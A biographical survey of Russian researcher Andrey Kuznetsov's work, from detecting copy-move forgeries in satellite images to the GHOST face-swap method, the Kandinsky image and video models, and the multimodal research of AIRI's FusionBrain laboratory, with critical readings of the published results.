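# Andrey Kuznetsov: from image forgery detection in Samara to AIRI's FusionBrain laboratory

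## Education and research on forged images in Samara

Andrey Vladimirovich Kuznetsov is a Russian computer vision researcher who has headed the FusionBrain laboratory at AIRI in Moscow since 2023. He studied and taught in Samara, where he spent more than a decade working on methods for detecting altered photographs and satellite images. He then led computer vision work at Sber and helped develop Kandinsky, a family of image generation models.

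Samara University (in full, Samara National Research University) was formerly Samara State Aerospace University. Sber, also known as Sberbank, is a Russian bank and technology group, and Sber AI is its artificial intelligence division. AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation that works closely with Sber.

Most of Kuznetsov's later work concerns generative and multimodal models. Generative models produce new images, text or other data resembling what they were trained on, and multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. These models represent a word or a piece of an image as an embedding, a list of numbers. Items with related content tend to have similar embeddings, so a program can compare a caption with a picture. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks with many layers, each of which updates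 every embedding based on the others around it.

### Education and posts

Kuznetsov graduated with honours in applied mathematics and informatics in 2010, according to *Kuznetsov, Andrey Vladimirovich*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of mathematical publications. He stayed on as a postgraduate and in 2013 received the degree of Candidate of Sciences, roughly equivalent to a PhD. According to his CV page, *Andrey Kuznetsov* on hello.cv, his thesis was on a method for detecting falsified remote sensing data, meaning satellite or aerial images of the Earth's surface.

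As a postgraduate, he was a trainee researcher at the Image Processing Systems Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. By 2016 he was a researcher there and a senior researcher in the university's remote sensing laboratory. He also became an associate professor in the department of geoinformatics and information security, though the public profiles don't say when. His Math-Net.Ru entry, *Kuznetsov, Andrey Vladimirovich*, lists presidential scholarships for young scientists in 2015–2017 and 2018–2020.

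His early co-authors came from the same two institutions. Nikolay Glumov, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote with him from 2010. Vladislav Myasnikov, who worked at both places, was his most frequent co-author in the years around the thesis. Mikhail Gashnikov, from Kuznetsov's department, joined him in the later work on satellite forgeries.

Several of Kuznetsov's profiles are out of date. One Math-Net.Ru entry still lists him as a senior researcher in Samara with 35 publications, and the other lists him as computer vision lead at Sber AI. Math-Net.Ru's mobile page, *Kuznetsov Andrey Vladimirovich*, is more current and includes AIRI among his organisations. Samara University's staff page, *Кузнецов Андрей Владимирович*, still listed him as an associate professor in January 2026. The newest publications on that page date from 2024, and the listing alone does not establish that he still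 teaches.

### Finding an exact copy

The thesis deals with what specialists call passive protection, in which the examiner has no watermark or original for comparison and must find signs of tampering in the image itself. In the year of his degree, Kuznetsov and Myasnikov (2013) combined a set of elementary checks into one procedure in *Constructing a Computational Procedure for Comprehensive Verification of Remote Sensing Data*. Kuznetsov went on to write most about copy-move forgery, in which a forger copies one part of an image over another, for example a patch of forest over a building. The patch's colours and grain fit because it comes from the same picture, but the repetition reveals the forgery.

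A copy-move detector slides a small window across the image and computes a short description of the pixels at each position. It then looks for windows with equal or similar descriptions and discards the matches that arose by chance.

Comparing every window directly with every other is impractical on a satellite image, because a picture of 5000 by 7000 pixels has about 35 million window positions and roughly 600 trillion pairs. In *The Algorithm for Copy-Move Detection on Digital Images*, Glumov, Kuznetsov and Myasnikov (2013) calculated a number, called a hash, from the pixels in each window and counted how often each hash occurred. A hash that occurs more than once marks a possible copy, and a second pass over the image locates it. Earlier methods divided the image into partly overlapping blocks and could miss a copied patch that fell between block positions. The hash method uses every position,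 and identical windows have identical hashes, so it cannot miss an unaltered copy at least as large as the window.

What makes this affordable is a rolling hash, an idea from the Rabin–Karp method of searching text. The pixels in a window serve as the digits of one long number. Take the row of decimal digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and a window three digits wide. The first hash is 314. To move the window one place to the right, the program subtracts the contribution of the departing digit, multiplies by 10 and adds the arriving digit:

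(314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141

It does not re-read the 1 and the 4 that the two windows share. Ordinary greyscale pixels have 256 possible values, so the base is 256 instead of 10. For a row of *b* pixels the rule is:

new hash = (old hash − departing pixel × 256^(*b*−1)) × 256 + arriving pixel

In two dimensions the same device can run down the columns and then across the column hashes.

These numbers soon become too large to use. Even a window of 5 by 5 pixels has about 10^60 possible contents, far more than any table could hold. Glumov and colleagues kept only the remainder after division by a large prime, such as 2^31 − 1. The rolling rule still works on remainders, but different windows can now share a hash, which is called a collision. With 97 as the divisor, 314 and 411 both leave a remainder of 23.

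They tested the method on three images from the SPOT-4 satellite that contained no copies, so every match was an error. Their best algorithm falsely matched an average of 5 positions in 100,000, or about 1,750 in an image of 35 million, which is few enough to check pixel by pixel.

Filtering accounts for much of this accuracy. The program accepts a match only when several overlapping windows match at once, in a fixed arrangement that the researchers call a structural pattern. Kuznetsov and Myasnikov (2013), in *Efficient Linear Local Features Based Copy-Move Detection Algorithm*, measured the effect on three SPOT-4 images of 4600 by 6400 pixels. Replacing single windows of 11 by 11 pixels with a pattern of four such windows, each shifted by a pixel, reduced the number of false matches from 1,550,186 to 235.

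Simple probability explains the fall. If the first figure is a count per image, about one position in 19 matched falsely. Four independent false matches would then coincide at about one position in 130,000, or about 226 positions in the image. The paper's main proposal, a more elaborate hash built from linear filters, added little by comparison. At best it reduced the figure from 235 to 225, and processing took 20–25% longer. In 2014 the two men published a conference paper, listed by Samara University, that combined the structural pattern with a two-dimensional rolling hash.

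### Finding an altered copy

This method detects only exact copies. If one pixel in the copied patch changes by a single brightness level, its window gets a different number, and the table does not record that the two windows were nearly alike. Forgers usually alter the patch. Retouching changes its brightness, and rotation moves its pixels, so the editing program has to calculate new values between them. Saving the file as a JPEG can by itself make the copy differ from the original, because the format rounds image data in small blocks and the two patches usually line up differently with the block boundaries.

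Kuznetsov had worked on this harder problem before the exact-match papers. In *Copy-Move Image Forensics Detection*, Glumov and Kuznetsov (2011) used features based on the Fourier–Mellin transform, a mathematical description of an image that tolerates geometric and brightness changes. In *A Copy-Move Detection Algorithm Based on Binary Gradient Contours*, Kuznetsov and Myasnikov (2016) instead described each window by the order of its brightness values.

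The starting point was the local binary pattern, a common way of describing texture. It compares a pixel with its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the centre and a 0 for each darker one. Noise in the central pixel can change the results of all eight comparisons. Binary gradient contours, which A. Fernández and colleagues had introduced for classifying textures, ignore the central pixel and compare its neighbours with one another along a closed path, so an error in one pixel affects at most two comparisons. The variant that did best on compressed images uses two paths, one through the four corners and one through the four side neighbours.

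Comparisons of this kind still hold after a uniform change of contrast. If two pixels have values of 120 and 100, and the forger halves the contrast and adds 10, they become 70 and 60, and the first is still brighter. The comparisons become less reliable when the contrast drops so far that rounding makes neighbouring values equal.

For each window, the program lists how often each code occurs. It stores these lists in a k-d tree, a structure for finding nearby points quickly, and retrieves the ten nearest neighbours of each. It keeps only pairs whose lists are very similar, and a second threshold is evidently meant to exclude windows that almost overlap completely. Finally, it calculates the shift between the two windows in each remaining pair and keeps the most frequent shift, because a pasted region produces many pairs with the same shift, while the shifts between chance matches point in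 all directions.

Kuznetsov and Myasnikov took ten greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels and made 120 forgeries from each, 40 per type of distortion. The results below compare the two-path variant with the local ternary pattern, a method related to the local binary pattern that treats small differences as a separate case. Each cell gives precision, normally the share of reported copies that are real, followed by recall, normally the share of real copies found.

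| Change to the copied patch | Binary gradient contours | Local ternary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 0.7–0.9 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| Contrast reduced to 0.2–0.3 | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.45 |
| White noise, variance 0.0002 | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.50 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.75 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.18 |

The advantage is clearest under heavy compression. Kuznetsov and Myasnikov concluded that their features work down to JPEG quality 50, while the others need 80 or more. That seems generous, because the program missed between 39% and 57% of the copies at quality 50. Their printed definitions of missed and false detections are the reverse of the usual ones, which leaves some doubt about which number is which, but the miss rate is in that range on either reading. The test set was small, came from their own forgery generator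 and included no rotated patches. They left geometric changes for later research.

### Forging satellite images and detecting the forgeries

By 2019 Kuznetsov was publishing on neural networks for forgery detection, and between 2020 and 2022 he and Gashnikov worked on both generating and detecting forgeries. Kuznetsov and Gashnikov (2020), in *Remote Sensing Data Retouching Based on Image Inpainting Algorithms in the Forgery Generation Problem*, studied how to erase part of a satellite image and fill the gap convincingly. They said they did this to supply test material for detectors and to develop tools for hiding part of the data inconspicuously.

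They compared three existing methods. The first, PatchMatch, fills the gap with similar fragments from elsewhere in the image. The second was a convolutional network, which analyses an image at several scales. The third was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network classifies images as real or artificial. The two are trained together, the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

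Other researchers had designed the GAN in this comparison for ordinary photographs. It first draws the missing contours inside the gap, continuing a road or the edge of a field, and then fills in colour and texture around those lines. This suits satellite images, where a broken road is easy to notice.

Kuznetsov and Gashnikov judged the GAN best in almost every case on 256 by 256 pixel images from Roscosmos and Google Earth. They dropped the convolutional network because it produced obvious artefacts. Since visual judgement is subjective, they also measured how much sharpness the filled area lost, and the loss was much smaller with the GAN than with PatchMatch. The GAN was slower, taking 7.91 seconds per image without a graphics processor, compared with 0.75 for PatchMatch. Sharpness is only a partial test of a forgery, and they did not measure how often the images deceived human viewers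 or detection programs.

Gashnikov and Kuznetsov (2022) then turned to detection. *Detection of Artificial Fragments Embedded in Remote Sensing Images by Adversarial Neural Networks* tested a detector that other researchers had designed for wholly generated images. The detector relies on a side effect of how most GANs enlarge an image, which is in effect to insert zeros between the existing values and then smooth the result. For example, a signal with the values 5 and 3 has the frequency spectrum 8, 2. Inserting zeros gives 5, 0, 3, 0, whose spectrum is 8, 2, 8, 2, which repeats the original. Smoothing should remove the second copy, but in common GANs some of it remains. The detector computes the spectrum of each colour channel and passes it to ResNet-34, an image classification network, which labels the whole picture real or artificial.

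Gashnikov and Kuznetsov first trained the detector on 2,194 real satellite images and 2,194 that a GAN had generated entirely from maps. They tested it on 928 real images and 928 in which the contour-based GAN had replaced only some areas. Accuracy was 0.58, little better than guessing, and the detector wrongly labelled about two thirds of the real images as artificial. They then trained it on part of this second collection and tested it on the remaining 372 images. Accuracy rose to 0.997, with only one error.

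They concluded that the detector is highly effective, even when only part of an image is false. The second experiment supports this conclusion for forgeries from a generator already represented in the training data. The first suggests that the detector performs much worse on forgeries from unfamiliar generators. However, the two collections also differed in their image sources and in how much of each picture was artificial, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the weaker performance. For an examiner who does not know what software a forger used, 0.58 may be the more relevant figure.

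## Work at Sber: face replacement and the Kandinsky image models

Alongside his academic career, Kuznetsov did freelance work in computer vision and machine learning through Upwork. His Math-Net.Ru biography mentions more than 20 completed projects, and his hello.cv profile more than 30. He also did multimodal research at a Samsung laboratory based at the St Petersburg department of the Steklov Mathematical Institute, though the only source for this is his own profile. He gives no dates for either job. According to the profile, he has researched multimodal generative models since 2018, but the 2019 papers it lists are on subjects such as tampered JPEG files and sports logos.

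The start of his work at Sber is also undated. He had arrived by February 2022, when *A new face swap method for image and video domains* (Chesakov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022) listed his affiliations as Sber AI and Samara University. He led computer vision work at Sber AI and, according to his own profile, became executive director for data science there in 2022. The speaker page for the YaTalks 2022 technology conference gives him nearly the same title.

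### Replacing faces and heads

The February 2022 report describes GHOST (Generative High-fidelity One Shot Transfer), a method for putting one person's face on another person's picture. Kuznetsov, who had written his thesis on detecting forgeries, helped develop it. "One shot" means that the method needs only one photograph of the new face and no retraining for each person. Chesakov and colleagues noted that flaws such as jittering faces and low resolution help experts recognise fakes, and they set out to remove those flaws.

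GHOST takes a person's identity from the source picture and everything else from the target picture. A face recognition network called ArcFace converts the source face into an identity vector, which changes little between photographs of the same person. A second network extracts the target's features, such as pose, expression and lighting, at several scales. A generator combines the vector and these features into a new face. This design comes from FaceShifter, an earlier system by other researchers.

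Training adjusts the program to reduce a number called the loss. The loss rises if the new face has a different identity vector from the source, if its other features differ from the target's, or if a discriminator network classifies it as artificial. When source and target show the same person, the output should match the target, so another part of the loss penalises any difference between them. FaceShifter used two copies of one picture for this, while GHOST can use different photographs of the same person. The team also added an eye loss, which compares the eye areas of the output and the target, because a gaze that wanders between video frames looks unnatural.

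The program then inserts the new face into the target picture. Pasting in a whole rectangle leaves a visible edge, so the program cuts out the face with a mask and blurs the mask's border. If the new face completely covers the old one, the mask grows, and the shape of the head carries over too. Otherwise the mask shrinks, the blur increases and only the centre of the face changes. Another network raises the resolution.

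The team measured identity retrieval to check whether the result still looked like the source. In the usual version of this test, a face recognition network compares each generated face with real faces of many people, and the score is the percentage of generated faces whose closest match is the right person. The table compares GHOST with the three strongest of its five competitors. The team measured the two errors after blending, and lower is better for both.

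| Method | Identity before blending | Identity after blending | Gaze error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 98.67 | 90.61 | 2.02 | 0.436 |
| HifiFace | 98.48 | 89.17 | 2.04 | 0.510 |
| SimSwap | 92.83 | 87.42 | 2.91 | 0.340 |
| FaceShifter | 97.38 | 82.02 | 2.48 | 0.420 |

GHOST had the best identity and gaze scores, but its lead over HifiFace was small, and SimSwap and FaceShifter both preserved the target's expression better. In the journal version, *GHOST*, Groshev, Maltseva and colleagues (2022) reported that the eye loss improved gaze preservation by 45% and identity retrieval by 2%. Kuznetsov was the fourth of five authors, according to the citation on GitHub, where the team published its code and trained models. He was first author of a short companion paper, *Computer vision approaches in high-fidelity multimedia* (Kuznetsov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022).

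*GHOST 2.0* (Groshev, Iashchenko et al., 2025) extended the work to whole heads, with Kuznetsov and Denis Dimitrov as corresponding authors. Heads are harder to replace than faces. Face recognition networks are trained on tightly cropped faces, so their identity vectors contain little information about hair or head shape. A new head also rarely covers the old one exactly, which leaves gaps in the background.

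The first of two modules, the Aligner, redraws the source head in the target's pose and expression. It builds on an earlier system, HeSer, which encoded pose and expression separately and let some of the target's appearance leak into the result. To find the cause, the team held one encoder at a neutral setting and looked at what the other changed. The expression encoder also captured pose, and the pose encoder mainly captured the target's appearance. The team replaced both with a single motion encoder. They also stretched the target picture unevenly before encoding it, which alters the person's apparent identity but keeps the pose and expression.

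The second module, the Blender, turns the redrawn head grey and recolours each part, such as the lips or hair, from the matching part of the target. A separate network fills the gaps in the background. If the target's long hair extends beyond the working area, a Kandinsky model can paint over the remaining hair.

At 512 by 512 pixels, viewers preferred the Aligner's output overall in 93% of cases, against 4% for HeSer and 3% for StyleHEAT, another system. They also chose it for likeness to the source in 83% of cases. StyleHEAT scored higher on an automatic measure of likeness, 0.673 to 0.628. That measure uses a face recognition network and largely ignores hair and head shape, but the team conceded that StyleHEAT may preserve identity better in frontal views. Viewers judged the redrawn head before blending, so their votes don't measure the quality of the finished replacement. Groshev and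 colleagues acknowledged that people use head replacement for fraud, and suggested that their results could help researchers build better deepfake detectors.

### How the 2023 Kandinsky model works

The Kandinsky family began with models that built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes word by word. According to Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), these were Malevich, released in November 2021, and its larger successor, Kandinsky 1.0, in June 2022. Kandinsky 2.0 switched to diffusion in November 2022.

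A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a picture *x* with random noise *ε*:

*z* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The number *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the share of noise grows. The network receives only the mixture *z* and the noise level, and estimates *ε* from them. Take a pixel with the value 0.5, noise of −1 and *a* = 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the pixel as (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over several dozen steps, using estimates that also depend on a text.

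In *Kandinsky*, Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues (2023) described a text-to-image model with 3.3 billion parameters. It first converts the user's text into embeddings with two existing networks. One is the text half of CLIP, which other researchers had trained to match captions with pictures, and the other is multilingual. The public service accepted prompts in Russian and English.

The next component, the image prior, takes the text embedding and estimates the embedding that a suitable picture would have. The two differ, even in CLIP, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. The main version of the prior is a transformer with a billion parameters that works by diffusion, removing noise from an embedding instead of from a picture. The team had first tried multilingual text encoders without a prior, but found that image embeddings gave better pictures.

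The third stage runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computing. A 256 by 256 pixel image in three colours contains 196,608 values, and the compressed version has 4,096. A network of 1.22 billion parameters removes noise from the compressed version, guided by the estimated image embedding and the text embeddings.

Finally, Sber-MoVQGAN turns the compressed version back into pixels. It is the team's adaptation of an existing autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. Before decoding, it replaces each group of compressed values with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. The selected entries also control the scale and offset of the decoder's internal values at each position in the picture. The team worked on this part because decoding had been the main limit on image quality.

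### What the 2023 tests measured

The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classification network converts a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones into lists of features. FID compares the features' averages and how they vary in the two sets, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. If there were only one feature, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures and 6 and 1 in the generated ones, the FID would be (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

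Razzhigaev and colleagues reported an FID of 8.03 on COCO-30K, a standard set of captioned photographs, against 8.59 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open model. Kandinsky 1.0 had scored 15.40. Some closed models did better, including Google's Imagen at 7.27. The team claimed the best score among open models in 2023, but this depends on their own measurement of 15.10 for a competitor called IF. IF's developers had reported 7.19, which would have put it ahead of Kandinsky.

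The team also compared several kinds of prior. The CLIP score in this table measures how well each picture matches its text, and higher is better.

| Prior | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, a single layer | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Residual network, 18 blocks | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion | 9.86 | 0.287 |
| None | 25.92 | 0.256 |

The simplest prior, a linear map, had the best FID, while the diffusion prior had the best CLIP score and did best in human votes. FID compares whole collections of images without using the captions, so a model can score well with realistic, varied pictures that only loosely follow the text. People judging a picture against a prompt notice when something is missing. The linear map probably produces a typical embedding for a given text, which is enough to make the collection look right, while the diffusion prior can lead to a more specific picture. The team didn't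 test this explanation.

The two headline figures, 3.3 billion parameters and an FID of 8.03, therefore belong to different versions of Kandinsky. The parameter count includes the billion in the diffusion prior, but the FID comes from the version with the linear prior. With the diffusion prior, which people preferred, Kandinsky scored 9.86, worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Razzhigaev and colleagues took the linear result as a hint that text and image embeddings have a roughly linear relationship. They trained a linear prior on only 500 pictures of cats, then asked for a picture of an astronaut riding a horse. The result was recognisable, but they published only one example and no score for the "cat prior".

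To guard against harmful images, they removed material marked as harmful or abusive from the training data and checked prompts for abusive text. They admitted that carefully written prompts might still produce harmful pictures, and advised developers to add their own filters. They released the trained model for anyone to use, including commercially, so a person running it privately could leave out the prompt check.

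### From Kandinsky 3 to video with sound

Kandinsky 3.0 followed in November 2023 with 11.9 billion parameters. Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues replaced the image prior with a much larger text encoder, which accounts for 8.6 billion of the parameters, and let the text embeddings guide the diffusion directly (*Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*, 2023). They ran about 500 experiments before choosing the design of the diffusion network. They found that pictures collected from the web included almost nothing related to Russian culture, so they added 200,000 labelled images of Soviet and Russian cartoons, famous people and places.

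For this generation the team stopped relying on FID because, as Arkhipkin, Vasilev and colleagues (2024) found in *Kandinsky 3*, it no longer tracked the improvements people could see once quality was high. Instead, they asked 12 people to compare pairs of pictures, with five judging each pair. The judges preferred pictures from a faster version, which needed only four denoising steps, but found that these pictures followed the text less well. The team therefore used the original model to compose a picture and the faster one to finish it. The public service also used GHOST to put the user's face into a scene generated by Kandinsky. The team added filters for both text and images, but warned again that some prompts might get through.

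The first Kandinsky video model also appeared in November 2023. In *FusionFrames*, Arkhipkin, Shaheen and colleagues (2023) kept the Kandinsky 3.0 image network fixed and added separate blocks that connect frames over time. This gave better results, in both automatic scores and human comparisons, than putting the time-related layers inside the existing image blocks, as most earlier systems did. The system first generates 16 keyframes, two per second, which outline the video. A second model then adds three frames in each of the 15 gaps, for a total of 61. The system scored 433 on the video counterpart of FID, the best result among the open systems in the comparison and second overall.

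Kandinsky 4.0, in December 2024, brought the transformer design to the family's diffusion models. Kandinsky 5.0 followed in November 2025 with six models for images and for videos of up to ten seconds, the largest with 19 billion parameters. In a change of approach to safety, its developers released it without a built-in content filter, arguing that this encourages innovation, and made users responsible for what they generate.

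*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a 29-billion-parameter model that Kandinsky Lab released in October 2026. The model generates five-second clips with matching sound and lip movements. Human judges clearly preferred it to the previous version. They rated the closed Seedance 2.0 higher for visual quality but preferred Kandinsky's speech.

### Kuznetsov's share in Kandinsky

On his hello.cv profile, Kuznetsov calls himself one of the core founders of the Kandinsky family. The published credits show a prominent role in 2023 and 2024 and a much smaller one afterward.

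| Work | Kuznetsov's place in the credits |
|---|---|
| *Kandinsky*, 2023 | Ninth of ten authors |
| *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*, 2023 | Eighth of nine authors, and a corresponding author |
| *FusionFrames*, 2023 | Fifth of six authors |
| *Kandinsky 3*, 2024 | Eleventh of twelve authors |
| Kandinsky 4.0, 2024 | Scientific consultant |
| *Kandinsky 5.0*, 2025 | Thanked, but not a contributor |
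| *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, 2026 | Neither a contributor nor thanked |

In all four papers, Kuznetsov is listed second to last and Dimitrov last. Anton Razzhigaev and Arseniy Shakhmatov are listed first on the 2023 image model paper, and Vladimir Arkhipkin, its fourth author, is listed first on the other three. In this field, the last positions usually go to the senior people who direct the work, while the first authors do most of the research and writing, but the order doesn't show who had which idea.

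Dimitrov worked on Kandinsky more continuously than Kuznetsov. His Startup Village speaker biography, *Denis Dimitrov*, describes him as head of Kandinsky Lab and one of the creators of the Kandinsky family since 2021. The credits in Dimitrov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, *Kandinsky 4.0 T2V Flash*, list him as project leader for version 4.0, and he supervised version 5.0. By then Kuznetsov was running FusionBrain at AIRI, and the 5.0 team thanked him as a member of that laboratory.

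The evidence for the founding period is weaker. The YaTalks page credits him with releasing Kandinsky and Kandinsky 2.0, but speakers often supply such biographies themselves. "One of the founders" is a fair description if it means a senior member of the team that built the early diffusion models. It is harder to establish whether he was central to the work in 2022, because the Kandinsky papers that carry his name begin in 2023.

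## The FusionBrain laboratory: building and analysing multimodal models

FusionBrain began as a competition in 2021, and Kuznetsov worked on it before he headed the group. Teams had to build one model for four tasks that researchers usually gave to separate models. Bakshandaeva, Dimitrov and colleagues described the contest and their own sample solution in *Many Heads but One Brain* (2021). Kuznetsov was the seventh of eleven authors. The paper gives his affiliation as AIRI, but his email address there, like Dimitrov's, starts with "ext", which suggests that both were outside collaborators at the time. The journal *Computer Optics* published the paper in 2023.

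### One model for four tasks

The models had to translate Java programs into Python, transcribe handwritten words, find objects in a picture from written descriptions, and answer questions about a picture. Some of the descriptions were written to match nothing in the picture. If a photograph showed a grey chair, for example, the model might have to look for a pink one and report that there was none.

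The organisers built their sample solution around GPT-2 Medium, an existing language model. They left its feed-forward layers, which process each embedding separately, unchanged. Extra input layers turned each kind of data into embeddings of the size GPT-2 uses. For handwriting, the program resized the picture to 128 by 512 pixels, cut it into 64 vertical strips and turned each strip into one embedding. GPT-2 thus received the picture in the same form as a text of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each task also had its own output layers, or "head". The head for finding objects produced 12 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a probability.

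The team trained one model on all four tasks and compared it with four models of the same design, each trained on a single task. They also tested leading specialised models. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Separate models | Shared model | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.309 |
| Handwriting | 0.533 | 0.587 | 0.761 |
| Finding objects | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.359 |
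| Questions about pictures | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.955 |

The shared model did better than the separate ones on three tasks, with the largest gain in handwriting recognition. Its handwriting score improved to 0.566 when Bakshandaeva and colleagues added the other two picture tasks, and improved further when they added code translation, which has little in common with reading handwriting. They had expected similar tasks to help each other most. They reported one score for each setup, so small differences, such as that between 0.193 and 0.191, mean little.

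Sharing also reduced the computing needed. The single model had 988 million parameters, against 3.28 billion for the four separate models together. It trained in 35 hours instead of 48.5, and the team estimated that this cut carbon emissions by 28%. The specialised models still performed far better, although the one for questions about pictures had the easier task of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

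The table covers only English data, but the competition also used Russian. Of the 41 teams, qbic won with a total score of 1.680 out of 4 on the full test. For the contest, the organisers also collected and publicly released 82,661 images of handwritten Russian words from school notebooks, the largest such collection at the time.

In *FusionBrain*, Kuznetsov, Dimitrov and Goncharova (2023) proposed models that would learn from many kinds of data, including audio, video, molecular structures and time series, and use what they learned on one task to do better on others. RUDOLPH, another early model, worked with text and images.

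### Leadership and authorship

At least two people led FusionBrain before Kuznetsov. An undated Math-Net.Ru profile, *Petiushko, Aleksandr Alexandrovich*, describes Aleksandr Petiushko, the last author of the competition paper, as the group's leader. AIRI's annual report for 2022 names Tatiana Shavrina, who also led the institute's natural language processing group. AIRI's *Annual report* for 2023 lists Kuznetsov as head and Dimitrov as scientific consultant. The reports don't give the month Kuznetsov took over. The group had become a laboratory by the *Annual report* for 2024.

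Kuznetsov listed fewer affiliations on his papers over the same period. In November 2023 he listed AIRI, Sber AI and Samara University, in May 2024 AIRI and Sber AI, and in February 2025 only AIRI.

He is the last author of the laboratory's report on OmniFusion, a model that answers questions about pictures, and of three studies of how transformers work internally. As with Kandinsky, this position fits a supervisory role. Elizaveta Goncharova is the first author of the OmniFusion report, and Anton Razzhigaev is the first author of the three studies. Matvey Mikhalchuk and Ivan Oseledets, AIRI's chief executive, co-authored all four.

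Kuznetsov's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists 32 papers, 24 of them from February 2025 to February 2026. Few people could do most of the work on nearly two papers a month, so his place in the author lists probably reflects his role as head of a productive laboratory.

### How OmniFusion answers questions about pictures

In November 2023, AIRI announced OmniFusion, a multimodal model that the FusionBrain group developed with scientists from Sber AI and SberDevices (AIRI, 2023). A user could show it a photograph of a meal and ask for a recipe, or ask it to explain a meme. To avoid the cost of training a large model from scratch, the team connected an existing image encoder to an existing language model.

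*OmniFusion Technical Report* (Goncharova, Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model works. First, the image encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces an embedding for each. One of the encoders used, a version of CLIP, divides a 336 × 336 pixel picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each.

The language model can't use these embeddings directly, because it was trained to process word embeddings. A small network called an adapter converts them into a form the model can use. The program puts a special marker at each end of the converted sequence, to separate the picture from the text, and adds the user's question. The language model then writes an answer one token at a time, as it would for ordinary text. The team used two seven-billion-parameter language models, Sber's GigaChat and the openly available Mistral.

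The team first trained only the adapter and the markers, on about 1.2 million captioned pictures. They then trained the system on more than 900,000 examples of tasks and conversations, most of them about pictures.

Goncharova and colleagues compared two main kinds of adapter. A simple two-layer network did better overall than a one-layer transformer, which scored up to four points lower on tasks that involved reading text in images. They suggested that CLIP's training on captions had already brought its image embeddings close to language, so a simple conversion was enough. The first Kandinsky paper had reached a similar conclusion from its linear prior. Goncharova's team also suspected that a larger adapter would need more training data, but they tested neither explanation separately.

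InternViT-6B, the largest of four image encoders, did best on seven of nine scores. But the larger of the two CLIP encoders did worse than the smaller one on all nine, which the team attributed to the larger encoder's lower image resolution.

They also combined CLIP with DINOv2, another image encoder. The best method added together features from every layer of both encoders. With GigaChat, this raised the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, from 57.20 to 60.87 when the model also received machine-read text from the picture. The score on science questions with pictures fell from 68.17 to 67.18.

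Small print is hard to read in a picture reduced to 336 by 336 pixels. For a high-resolution version, the team cut larger pictures into tiles, encoded each tile separately and added an encoding of the whole picture to preserve the overall scene. On DocVQA, which tests question answering about documents, this version scored 46.76, compared with 38.44 for the standard version with InternViT, though the two also used different encoders. Adding 20,000 Russian document examples to the training data produced a larger gain, raising the score to 62.82.

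The table compares OmniFusion with versions of LLaVA, an open model of similar design. VQAv2 contains general questions about pictures, POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not there, MMMU contains questions from many academic subjects, and MM-Vet tests combinations of skills. The TextVQA scores were measured without giving the models machine-read text.

| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | POPE | MMMU | MM-Vet |
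|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78.50 | 46.07 | 85.87 | 35.30 | 30.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 79.52 | 48.73 | 85.92 | 34.80 | 36.70 |
| OmniFusion, InternViT | 80.08 | 56.48 | 84.14 | 35.40 | 35.10 |
| LLaVA-Next 7B, high resolution | 80.06 | 64.85 | 86.40 | 35.10 | 44.08 |
| OmniFusion, high resolution | 80.94 | 63.50 | 87.21 | 36.60 | 39.40 |

OmniFusion was competitive with the open models of early 2024, but it did not lead on every benchmark. Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model, scored higher on MM-Vet (47.30), and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored higher on MMMU (56.80). AIRI's 2023 report stated that OmniFusion matched or surpassed LLaVA on ten tests with a language model about half the size, but in the later figures the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was ahead on POPE and MM-Vet. The InternViT version of OmniFusion also needs an image encoder with about six billion parameters, which removes most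 of the difference in total size.

The team released the Mistral version with its weights and training code. With the combined encoders, it scored slightly lower than the GigaChat version on most tests.

### The geometry of embeddings

The three studies of transformers examine the embeddings inside language models rather than the models' answers. In the first, *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues fed text from English Wikipedia to existing models and measured how the embeddings were spread out in each layer.

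One measure was anisotropy, which Razzhigaev and colleagues defined as the share of the embeddings' total variance that lies along the direction of greatest variance. If the variances along three directions are 9, 1 and 1, the anisotropy is 9/11, or about 0.82. If all three are equal, it is about 0.33.

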